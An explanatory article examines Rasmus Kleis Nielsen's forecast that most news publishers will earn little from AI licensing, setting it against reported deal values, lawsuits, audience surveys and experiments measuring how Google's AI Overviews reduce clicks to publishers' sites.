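# Rasmus Kleis Nielsen on publishers' deals with AI companies and lost search traffic

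## Who is Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, and what are publishers and AI companies arguing about?

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen is a Danish communication scholar who studies the business of news and its dependence on large technology companies. He directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, from 2018 to 2024, and is now a professor at the University of Copenhagen. Since 2023, news publishers and AI companies have been arguing over whether AI companies should pay for journalism, and how much. In *Publishers find the AI era not all that lucrative* (2024), an essay for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site on the future of journalism, Nielsen predicted that most publishers would get no meaningful revenue from licensing their content to technology companies.

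He had spent most of the previous decade at Oxford. The University of Oxford made him its first Professor of Political Communication in 2017, when he was already the Institute's director of research, and he became the Institute's director the following year. The Reuters Institute (2024) announced that he would step down at the end of September 2024. But Nielsen (2024), in *New job at the University of Copenhagen*, wrote that he would keep working with his Oxford colleagues on AI and on the *Digital News Report*, the Institute's annual survey of how people find and use news. Eidosmedia's *The Impact of AI on the newsroom* cites the report's 2025 edition with Nic Newman as first author and Nielsen among the four others.

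### Why publishers work with companies they distrust

Publishers had spent years dealing with Google and Facebook before AI companies asked for their articles, and Nielsen had studied how they did it. In *Dealing with digital intermediaries*, Nielsen and Ganter (2017) studied one large European news organisation through 13 interviews, most of them with senior staff. (Sarah Anne Ganter is a communication scholar now at Simon Fraser University in Canada.) They chose this organisation because it had more money, a stronger digital operation and more political influence than most. They reasoned that if even its managers felt they were losing control, weaker publishers would feel it more, and the managers did feel that way. Editors wanted the readers that search and social media could bring them immediately, while strategists worried about where the dependence would lead. The organisation kept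 trying new products for fear of missing out, though nobody could easily estimate their costs and benefits.

For their later book, *The power of platforms*, Nielsen and Ganter (2022) expanded their research to more than fifty interviews at publishers and platforms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The published extract describes publishers who still control the making of news but have less and less control over the channels through which people reach it. In the extreme case, which they call "platformed publishing", a news organisation publishes mainly to other companies' services and has almost no say over distribution. Most of the publishers they studied were far from that point and worked hard to avoid it.

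Nielsen's view is that publishers kept dealing with the platforms because they thought the gains outweighed the risks. He told Hendrix (2022), in an interview for the podcast *The Sunday Show*, that it was disrespectful and wrong to call them naive about those risks. When Facebook launched new video products during a public row with the news industry, it easily found partners, including some loud critics, and often paid them nothing. Publishers could refuse to deal with a platform, as The Times of London did when it kept its pages out of Google's search results for a long stretch after 2009, but that meant giving up visits from the dominant search engine. Nielsen said that even strong publishers would admit in private that they had very limited leverage.

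The book came out in April 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. Part of it still fits, since a few very large companies again face thousands of publishers, many of which sign deals while complaining. But the earlier arrangement with platforms gave publishers readers straight away. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, identifies another change. Meta used to tell governments that it did not need news on its services. AI developers plainly do use news, and in negotiations they maintain that they need neither ask nor pay for it.

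### One article, three effects on income

Suppose a regional newspaper spends three weeks finding out why the local hospital closed its maternity ward, and publishes the story on its website.

Under the arrangement that held for some twenty years, a resident typed a few words into Google, saw the headline with a line or two of text, and clicked. That click is a referral, a visit to a publisher's site that begins on another service. The newspaper can earn from the visit in two ways. Advertisers pay for the space around the story, usually a tiny amount per view, so the newspaper needs many views. It can also ask the visitor to subscribe, or to take a free newsletter that may lead to a subscription later. Few first-time visitors do, but a publisher that stops reaching new readers eventually runs short of new subscribers. Doug Leeds, who co-founded a licensing body called Really Simple Licensing,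 described this arrangement to Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute in 2026 as the internet's "implied contract", under which search engines could take a little content as long as they sent people back.

An AI company first uses the hospital story for training, which means using articles to build a model before anyone asks it a question. The company's software copies the story along with a vast number of other pages, and the training process repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. One regional story makes almost no difference to the result. Even a very large publisher supplies only a small part of the data. According to the Tow Center, the New York Times found that its content made up 1.2 percent of a reconstruction of the data behind GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training in itself doesn't take readers away from the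 newspaper, but the newspaper loses a fee it might have charged.

A trained model has no information about events after its training data ends, which is a serious limitation for news. AI companies therefore also use articles through retrieval, which means fetching them when a user asks a question so that the answer can draw on them. (Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) If someone asks a chatbot why a hospital ward closed, for example, the system finds the newspaper's story and gives the text to the model, which uses it to write an answer, perhaps with a link. Training may use an article only once, but retrieval can use it thousands of times, and each use can be counted, which makes it possible to charge by use. Retrieval also favours publishers that have the day's news over those with the largest archives.

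Publishers can also lose readers who get their answer on the search page. For many searches, Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. If the summary explains that the hospital could not recruit enough midwives, the resident may have no reason to click. Searches that end without a visit to any outside website are called zero-click searches. In this case, the newspaper loses both the advertising view and the chance to gain a subscriber. How many visits publishers have lost this way is an empirical question, and there is some dispute about the answer.

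Retrieval and the lost visit often happen within the same few seconds, but they are separate problems. A chatbot can retrieve a newspaper's story and still send a reader to it. The newspaper can also lose a visit without anyone retrieving its text, if the chatbot's summary drew on a rival's rewrite of the same facts. A payment for retrieval would then go to the rival, so the newspaper could be worse off and still be owed nothing under any licence.

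### What publishers sell, and what they sue over

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher in cash, credits or a share of revenue to use its content. The other terms vary. Tobitt (2026) gives the announced terms of dozens of deals in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette. The Associated Press let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, train on its archive back to 1985. Le Monde lets Perplexity, an AI search company, use its content in answers with links, but not for training. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, allowed OpenAI to use its content for both training and answers, including summaries of articles that readers must pay for.

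Payment varies as much. Amazon pays the British publisher Reach according to how much of its content it uses. ProRata, a start-up that builds AI search on licensed articles, gives half the revenue from each answer to the publishers whose work contributed to it. Many publishers also get technology. For example, the Guardian can build products with OpenAI's tools, and Le Monde got Perplexity's answer engine for its own site and apps. The invented newspaper might get an annual fee and some software in return for giving an AI company access to its archive and the right to show short extracts of new stories with a link.

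Outsiders can rarely tell what such a package is worth. Nielsen complained in Nieman Lab that there is often "zero transparency" about the terms, and that a headline figure may combine cash with credits and revenue not yet earned. The deals are also hard to count. Tobitt reports that the AI agreements Google announced in December 2025 probably involve cash, but they are commercial partnerships to test new features, not licences.

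Publishers who sue rely on the basic copyright rule that whoever owns a text decides who may copy it. They say that AI companies copied millions of their articles without permission to build commercial products. Most of the American cases turn on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, depending among other things on what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original. The argument now covers retrieval as well as training. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises a brief from October in which the New York Times and other publishers contend that neither use is fair. They also deny that they gave an implied licence, which is permission that a court could infer from their conduct without a written contract.

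Publishers mostly allege that they are losing readers. When the New York Times sued, it said that chatbots threatened to divert current and potential subscribers, reducing its revenue from subscriptions, advertising and licensing. It asked for damages and for the destruction of models trained on its work. OpenAI replied that nobody uses ChatGPT in place of a Times subscription, and that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to make the system repeat its articles. Eight American dailies owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital also complained that ChatGPT had attributed false claims to them, including medical ones.

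### Signing and suing, 2023 to 2026

The Associated Press signed a deal with OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer followed on 13 December. On 27 December, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft after negotiating for nine months without reaching an agreement.

More publishers signed deals with AI companies than sued them in 2024. Le Monde, the Spanish group Prisa, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media, Time and Condé Nast all signed with OpenAI between March and August. Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, told staff that the deal began to make up for revenue the company was losing as search changed. The Intercept, the Alden newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued instead. In October, the News Corp companies that publish the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity, five months after their parent had signed with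 OpenAI.

Suing one AI company while licensing journalism to another soon stopped looking odd. The New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025 while its case against OpenAI went on, and in December it sued Perplexity as well. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025), which introduced a public tracker of such disputes, reported that Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, had sued Google under competition law instead of copyright law. Whether a publisher sues or licenses seems to depend less on principle than on which AI company it is dealing with and what that company has offered.

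In February 2026 publishers began to act in groups. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph launched SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for AI licensing but lets its members make their own deals. The organisation that negotiates for nearly all Danish news publishers announced a suit against OpenAI. In March, Reach signed with Amazon and News Corp signed with Meta. By June the Brazilian newspaper Folha, which had sued OpenAI, had signed a deal with it. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reported that Google was exploring new kinds of AI partnership that month. Also in June, A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, told an industry congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented", according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why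 (and how)*.

The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in early September, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*. Less than two years earlier, both newspapers had been among five newsrooms to receive grants for AI projects funded by the same two companies. By October, more than forty additional organisations, including the New York Times, had joined the publisher coalition SPUR. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, counted around 20 OpenAI deals with publishers and a similar number of active lawsuits. A market in paid retrieval was also forming, though Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, judged that the buyers were setting its terms. In November, the New York Times case had still not reached trial, and the publishers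 were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without one, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

These examples aren't representative of the industry. CJR pointed out that most news publishers lack the means for a formal deal or a lawsuit, and Nielsen's forecast is mainly about those publishers.

### Where to find Nielsen's views

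Nielsen has written little on this subject as sole author. His Nieman Lab essay is the most important source because he wrote it alone, it deals directly with licensing, and it makes a testable prediction. But it is short and takes its figures from two deals and one survey. In a second essay from 2024, *How the news ecosystem might look like*, Nielsen argues that public uptake of AI will shape journalism's place in an AI-based information system as much as almost anything else, and that discussions focused on technology companies tend to overlook it.

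Nielsen explains his reasoning at greater length in interviews, but the long one with Hendrix predates ChatGPT and concerns search and social media. When asked in that interview what should be done about the power of platforms, he set out tests for a good policy but declined to pick one. He and Ganter similarly ended their book with a question to the reader. If Nielsen hasn't endorsed a remedy, that is therefore only weak evidence that he opposes it.

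The *Digital News Report* rests on large surveys, so it is far better evidence than any essay of what the public does. It is weaker evidence of what Nielsen thinks, because it has five authors and any of them may have written a given sentence. Articles that other people write for the Reuters Institute, such as Adami's on collective bargaining, are not statements of his views, even though he keeps a post there. His blog and social media posts are his own and are dated, so they help show how he reacted to a particular deal or ruling, but a remark of a few lines can't be treated as a worked-out argument.

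## How much does Nielsen expect publishers to earn from AI licensing?

Nielsen expects most news publishers to earn next to nothing from AI licensing. He expects the few that get a deal to add at most a few percent to their revenue. He made this prediction for 2025 in his December 2024 Nieman Lab essay. Sara Fischer of the news site Axios had written that AI was proving lucrative for publishers looking to offset slower advertising and subscription fatigue. Nielsen replied that most publishers would find no technology company interested in paying for their content.

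Nielsen noted that there were dozens of deals, while the world has many thousands of news publishers. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, cited a Tow Center figure of at least 26 publishers signing between January and early October 2024. Nielsen also noted that most of those with deals were large English-language publishers, often upmarket ones, whereas most news organisations are neither large nor upmarket, and most don't publish in English.

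Keeping the terms secret weakens publishers that are still waiting for an offer. Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute writing in his own name, argued that a large group might pay economists to work out what its articles are worth. A small outlet can't afford that and has no published prices to compare, so it may have to accept what it is offered.

One deal with a known cash value was OpenAI's with Dotdash Meredith, the American publisher of People and Allrecipes. OpenAI was paying about $16 million a year, according to the accounts of Dotdash Meredith's parent company, IAC. Dotdash Meredith was on course for more than $1.5 billion in revenue in 2024, so the payments came to about 1 percent of that. Nielsen's other example was Axel Springer, whose OpenAI deal was said to bring in about $10 million a year, well under 1 percent of its media revenue.

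He expected the decline of print to affect both companies' revenue far more in 2025 than OpenAI would. His figures make that plausible. Print brought in more than a third of Dotdash Meredith's revenue, or at least $500 million, so a fall of just over 3 percent in print revenue would cancel out the OpenAI fee. Dotdash Meredith is an imperfect guide to the news industry, though, because it mostly publishes lifestyle and celebrity magazines.

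Nielsen also cited a survey of news leaders that the Reuters Institute had run about a year earlier, while he was its director. In it, 35 percent expected most of the licensing money from AI companies to go to big media companies, and another 48 percent expected very little for any news company. Nielsen said both groups had been right so far, because the big companies had got most of the deals and the deals were small. The survey shows that his pessimism was already common among news leaders, but it is not separate evidence of what AI companies would pay.

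### What the known deals are worth

Most of the sums made public since then are about as small as Nielsen predicted. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tobitt cites, or nearly 1 percent of the newspaper's 2024 revenue. News Corp has done better than any other news publisher whose terms are known. Its five-year agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*, and Meta is to pay it up to $50 million a year for at least three years. News Corp reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June 2026.

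| Licensing deal | Reported value per year | Share of the publisher's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | about $16 million | about 1% |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | about $10 million | well under 1% of media revenue |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million | nearly 1% |
| News Corp and OpenAI | about $50 million | about 0.6% |
| News Corp and Meta | up to $50 million | up to about 0.6% |

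Together, the two News Corp deals would bring in about $100 million in a full year, or 1.1 percent of revenue. That percentage favors Nielsen's argument a little, because News Corp's revenue also includes book sales and property websites, and a fairer test would count only journalism. The company's News Media division took in $574 million in the June quarter, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026), which suggests roughly $2.3 billion a year. The deals would equal a little over 4 percent of that. Their share of all journalism revenue must be lower, because the Wall Street Journal belongs to a separate division, Dow Jones, whose revenue would also count. So even for News Corp, the deals stay within "a few percent" of revenue.

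Nielsen used Dotdash Meredith to show how little licensing brings in, but the company is now the best evidence against him. It has since changed its name to People Inc. and signed with Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from "licensing and other" sources rose 49 percent to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, while digital advertising fell 8 percent. A Japanese trade report, *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), put digital revenue for the quarter at $289 million, up 2 percent. Licensing and other income was therefore 18 percent of digital revenue.

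Not all of that money comes from AI companies. The company said Meta and Apple News were significant contributors, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, and Apple News is a news app. The AI share can still be roughly estimated. A 49 percent rise to $52.7 million is an increase of about $17 million on the same quarter a year earlier, which already included about $4 million from OpenAI. If the entire increase came from AI companies, they would now be paying about $21 million a quarter, or 7 percent of digital revenue. Nielsen's own calculation used total revenue, including print. The parent company's total revenue was $436.7 million in the previous quarter, according to StockStory's *People (NASDAQ:PPLI) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations, Stock Soars* (2026), which would make the share about 5 percent.

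That estimate is probably too high, since Apple News may account for part of the increase. But without the extra $17 million from licensing in the broad sense, People Inc.'s digital revenue would have fallen by about 4 percent instead of rising by 2. Nielsen asked in 2024 whether such money was a game changer and answered "Hardly". He was forecasting 2025, so these 2026 figures don't refute him, but they do suggest that a publisher able to sign several AI companies at once can earn more than his upper estimate.

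### Who still has no deal

The other half of the forecast, that most publishers would get nothing, has held up better. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* lists sixteen announcements for 2025, and the same publishers appear repeatedly. USA Today's owner signed with Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta, and the Associated Press signed with Google and Microsoft.

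The deals now favour English-language publishers somewhat less. In 2025 the French news agency AFP signed with the AI company Mistral, the Norwegian group Schibsted signed with OpenAI, and Google's pilot programme included Der Spiegel, El País and the Indonesian newspaper Kompas. These are mostly leading publishers in their own countries. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google news executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to be signing one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. If he is right, a publisher's size in its own country matters more than its language, and a country's second-largest newspaper is unlikely to get a deal from OpenAI.

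Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, summarised a report from the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against monopolies. According to the report, about 35 publishers had agreements with OpenAI, around 20 outlets were in Perplexity's programme, and Microsoft's content marketplace launched with eight invited publishers. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English were largely absent.

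The large number of publications covered by some deals doesn't necessarily contradict this. ProRata had signed more than 500 publications by June 2025, but Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast on media and AI and keeps a list of 99 licensing deals, said that as far as he knew ProRata's publishers hadn't been paid yet, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Gannett's agreement with Perplexity covered more than 200 local titles because they share an owner with USA Today. An independent paper of the same size has no parent company to negotiate for it.

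Mumsnet, a smaller publisher whose British parenting site holds more than six billion words of discussion, proposed that OpenAI license them. Its founder, Justine Roberts, said OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data that is "not easily accessible online". Mumsnet is more a forum than a news publisher, but most news sites face the same difficulty because much of what they would like to sell is already on the open web.

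Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, described News Corp's OpenAI deal as an exception that other publishers mistake for a baseline. He said in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who thinks licensing will save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". Purcell has tried licensing himself, as Man of Many is one of the publishers that signed with ProRata.

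By October 2026 the large agreements seemed to be slowing down, and Pachal warned publishers still waiting for one that "the line may have stopped moving" (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, 2026). But more deals followed in November. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid a news publisher for the first time (Ehsan, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, 2026). The publisher, the Associated Press, already had several deals. Condé Nast, which already had deals with OpenAI and Amazon, added one with Meta.

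Apple's announcement on 30 November is a more serious challenge to Nielsen. Apple will pay publishers whose reporting appears in answers from its assistant Siri (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). It has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local (Editor and Publisher, *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*). In August, *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) had described talks over sums of at least $100 million. Apple has not disclosed the terms, but two people familiar with the deals told The Information that Apple would divide a set pool of money according to how much it used each publisher's content (*Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*). If the pool stays the same size, each new publisher whose work Siri uses leaves less for the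 others, so a local newspaper could earn very little from its contract.

At least some technology companies are now interested in paying for local news, but it is unknown whether they will pay a meaningful amount. Nielsen doesn't appear to have published a revised forecast since 2024.

### Revenue or profit?

The best objection to Nielsen's arithmetic is that he compares licensing income with revenue when he should compare it with profit. A publisher has already paid for the articles it licenses, so the deal costs it almost nothing apart from lawyers and some technical work. Nearly every dollar therefore becomes profit, whereas most ordinary revenue goes on salaries, printing, marketing and other expenses.

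A hypothetical publisher with $100 million in revenue and a 10 percent profit margin earns $10 million a year. If an AI company pays it $1 million, or 1 percent of revenue, for a licence that costs nothing to fulfil, profit rises by 10 percent to $11 million. The percentage increase in profit equals the deal's share of revenue divided by the profit margin, so the same deal matters more to a less profitable publisher. With a margin of 2 percent, the $1 million would raise profit by half.

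Licensing income is also a larger share of profit than of revenue at real companies. Donnelly reports in *The Economics of an AI Future Doesn't Work for Publishers* that Dotdash Meredith had operating income of $106.9 million in 2024. A year of OpenAI's payments equalled about 15 percent of that, compared with 1 percent of revenue. At News Corp, $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta would be about 6 percent of the $1.63 billion that its divisions earned before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the year to June 2026. Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, called such income "gravy" and argued that News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI could exceed the profits of most of its publications.

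Nielsen granted in the essay that one could call Dotdash Meredith's deal lucrative "in the sense of having a fat margin", because OpenAI was almost certainly paying for content that the publisher would have produced anyway. He didn't work out how that margin affected profit. He should have, because the effect on profit explains why sensible executives sign deals that look tiny beside their revenue.

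But licensing profit lasts only as long as the contract, and a publisher that uses it to hire reporters will have to find the money elsewhere if the AI company doesn't renew. The fixed newsroom costs that make a licence profitable also make losing readers expensive. Donnelly imagined chatbots replacing half of Google's use and sending publishers 96 percent fewer visitors. On those assumptions, which he called aggressive, Dotdash Meredith would lose over $240 million a year, about fifteen times what OpenAI pays it. A high margin also does nothing for publishers without a deal, and Nielsen expected most publishers not to have one.

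### His advice to publishers

Nielsen thought only a dramatic political intervention was likely to change this outcome. He told publishers not to wait for one, or for "the Godot of elusive AI licensing deals", but to make something people will give their attention to and perhaps pay for. He hoped most publishers would find the bad news liberating, because they could get on with helping people make sense of the world beyond their own experience.

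This is sound advice for a small newsroom, where an editor could spend months pursuing OpenAI for a small chance of a small sum. The newsroom can still seek licensing money by joining a marketplace, which takes far less effort than negotiating alone and doesn't require it to change what it covers. Executives who have signed deals don't necessarily disagree with Nielsen. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., told a Press Gazette event that publishers need great brands and great audiences first, and that those who make themselves essential will be fine.

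Payment by use could let a publisher with popular reporting earn from both readers and AI companies, but the conflict could remain because the two may want different things. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could be particularly useful to Meta, which is building shopping features into its assistant. A publisher seeking that money would write more about products, whereas Nielsen advised writing for people who want to understand the world.

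## What is AI search doing to news traffic, and what does Nielsen make of it?

Nielsen told publishers to pursue readers instead of AI companies' money, but AI search may make readers harder to reach. He has written much more about why people would use AI than about how many visits publishers would lose. In *How the news ecosystem might look like*, he pointed out that companies can spend billions on a technology that few people turn out to want, as with the metaverse and virtual reality. He expected generative AI to do better, because much of the public would probably treat it as they had search engines and social media. Most people don't love those services and can see that the companies behind them are self-interested, but they use them anyway, arguably because they find them useful on balance. He called this attitude "AI pragmatism".

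If he is right, publishers can't rely on distrust of AI to protect them. Many people who doubt AI-written news also doubt much of the news they already get, and coming across rubbish online "does not automatically make them value your content more". Nielsen expected only some publishers to stand out.

He also thought AI would spread mainly through products people already used, such as search engines, browsers and office software, and less through separate products like ChatGPT. It might become so ordinary that people hardly noticed it.

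### Was AI a bubble?

In the same essay, Nielsen wrote that AI was unlikely to have anything like the short-term impact the hype suggested. "It looks a lot like a bubble," he wrote, "and bubbles eventually burst." He compared it to the dot-com crash, which left useful things behind, and expected AI's later impact to be profound.

In the six countries that Nielsen and his colleagues survey every year, the share of people using a standalone AI tool each week rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2026. Daily use quadrupled to 28 percent, according to a summary of the latest survey in the research notebook fg-zettelkasten (2026).

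Despite these figures, he could still be right about a bubble, since investors can overpay for a product that more and more people use. In October 2025, he quoted a Financial Times article on Bluesky (rasmuskleis.bsky.social, 2025) arguing that earlier technologies had brought real change even though their bubbles burst. But his short-term forecast now looks too cautious for search, where AI answers became routine within about a year. It has held up better for news, where only 9 percent of people in the six countries use AI each week, though that is three times the 2024 figure.

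### What people say about AI answers

The best survey evidence on AI answers in search comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which Nielsen wrote with Felix Simon and Richard Fletcher. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in June and July 2025. In the previous week, 54 percent had seen an AI-generated answer to a search, while 34 percent had used a standalone AI tool. Another 19 percent didn't know whether they had seen an AI answer. Both results fit what Nielsen had expected. In France, where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews, only 29 percent had seen an AI answer, compared with 70 percent in Argentina.

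The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), by the same three authors, added Australia, Finland and Norway. This time 57 percent had seen AI answers in search, as Simon (2026) reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Asked why they used AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. These reasons are close to what Nielsen meant by pragmatism.

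But people who use AI mostly trust it. Simon reports that 75 percent of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, found that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. People may try chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use. The chapter favours the first explanation because using a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice, whereas people often come across news on social media by accident. Nielsen's argument therefore seems to fit chatbots less well than AI answers in search, which appear without anyone asking for them. In the 2025 survey, half of those who had seen AI answers in search said they trusted them.

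Of the people who had seen such answers, 33 percent said they always or often clicked the links, 37 percent said they sometimes did, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did. Among those who trusted the answers, 46 percent clicked regularly, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them, even though people who doubt an answer have a reason to check it. Those who trusted the answers may have wanted more detail, or may have come to trust them by checking the sources.

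Across 27 markets, only 4 percent of people always or often click through to news from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from search, according to the chapter on chatbots. The chatbot figure is low partly because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9 percent of them use chatbots for news. GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, puts the share at 42 percent among people who do.

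Publishers can't use these percentages to calculate how many visits they have lost. The percentages are based on counts of people rather than searches, and someone who "often" clicks may still ignore most of the answers they see. People also misremember what they do online, and the panels over-represent the well educated and politically active.

### What happened when researchers hid AI Overviews

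Experiments can measure the effect on clicks directly. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to keep a desktop Chrome extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google, to Google without AI Overviews, or to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. When it removed an AI Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

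Those two groups made 70,132 searches, 42 percent of which triggered an AI Overview. The extension recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare searches that triggered one across both groups.

| Type of search | Clicks to outside sites per search, ordinary Google | Clicks per search, AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
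| AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No AI Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

An AI Overview cut clicks to outside websites by 38 percent and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54 to 72 percent. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 percent. People with AI Overviews didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. They were also no more satisfied with their searches than people without AI Overviews.

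The whole effect came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. That doesn't prove that moving them down would restore the clicks, because Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions.

The loss across all searches is much smaller than 38 percent, because most searches didn't trigger an AI Overview. On these figures, 100 ordinary searches would produce about 53 clicks, roughly 15 percent fewer than the 62 or so they would produce if Google showed no AI Overviews. That loss would grow if Google showed them more often. AI Mode might reduce clicks further, but many people assigned to it dropped out or installed other software to avoid it, so the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

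A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, also found that publishers got fewer referrals and users had no better experience, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*. Other methods have given smaller estimates. An analysis of British publishers in Press Gazette found that an AI Overview made people 18 percent less likely to click through to a source.

Agarwal and Sen measured clicks to websites of every kind, and news may fare differently. Google disables AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news and shows a row of news stories instead, but it shows AI Overviews for questions about the background. On the day the maternity ward in the earlier example closes, a resident who searches for the news might well see the newspaper's headline. A month later, the same resident might ask why hospitals are closing maternity wards and get a summary. If so, AI Overviews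 are a bigger threat to the three-week investigation than to the first report of the closure.

### Google's account of clicks

Google says that the clicks it sends from pages with AI Overviews are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how long people stayed on the sites they clicked through to or how often they left immediately. Click quality matters in principle, because publishers earn more from a reader who stays and subscribes than from several who leave at once.

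Even if the visits were better, a publisher that lost 38 percent of its clicks would need each remaining click to be worth about 60 percent more to break even. The links inside AI Overviews don't help much either, as they accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks in the experiment.

Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google had also objected to how University of Washington researchers measured referrals. The researchers estimated that AI Overviews had reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. That is far below 38 percent, but it covers all visits to Wikipedia from search, including those from searches without an AI Overview.

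### What publishers' traffic records show

Publishers' own records look worse than that. Chartbeat, which measures traffic on thousands of websites, found that over two years search referrals fell by 60 percent at small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47 percent at medium-sized ones and 22 percent at large ones (more than 100,000), according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*. Page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots together still supplied less than 1 percent of page views from referrals.

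Yet total page views fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios described as normal for a year without major elections. Total views fell less than search traffic because search is only one source of readers. If a site gets 20 of every 100 page views from Google Search and loses 34 percent of them, it loses about seven of the 100, and it may gain some back through newsletters, its app or direct visits. The 6 percent figure also compares yearly averages, so it gives less weight to losses late in 2025. And because large publishers have most of the page views, a small publisher can lose more than half its search visits without much effect on the total.

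More recent figures are worse. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, reported that American visits to top news sites fell from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The figures, from the measurement company Similarweb, cover roughly 100 sites, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*. The drop of about 30 percent includes visits from all sources, not just search. It probably exaggerates the underlying decline, because it is measured from the month of a presidential election, when people read far more news than usual.

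Traffic records can't show how much of any fall is due to AI. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) found that search referrals to publishers were stable until May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, and fell afterwards. But Google also made a major change to its rankings that August. Visits from people who went straight to publishers' sites fell too, which AI Overviews don't obviously explain. The experiment avoids this problem, because changes in the news or in Google's rankings would affect both groups equally. But it lasted only two weeks, so it can't show whether people's habits change over the years.

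In some places, search traffic has barely fallen. Bruns (2025) reports in *Do Changes to Search Actually Affect Web Traffic to News Outlets?* that the media researcher Merja Myllylahti compared visits to New Zealand news sites in 2018 and 2025 and found that search traffic was fairly stable while social media traffic had declined. Comparing only those two years could miss a rise followed by a recent fall. Press Gazette reported that referrals to premium British publishers fell by an average of 7.1 percent in the first half of 2025, with wide variation between topics. These examples make it unlikely that AI has cut every publisher's search traffic by a third, but both predate the latest American figures.

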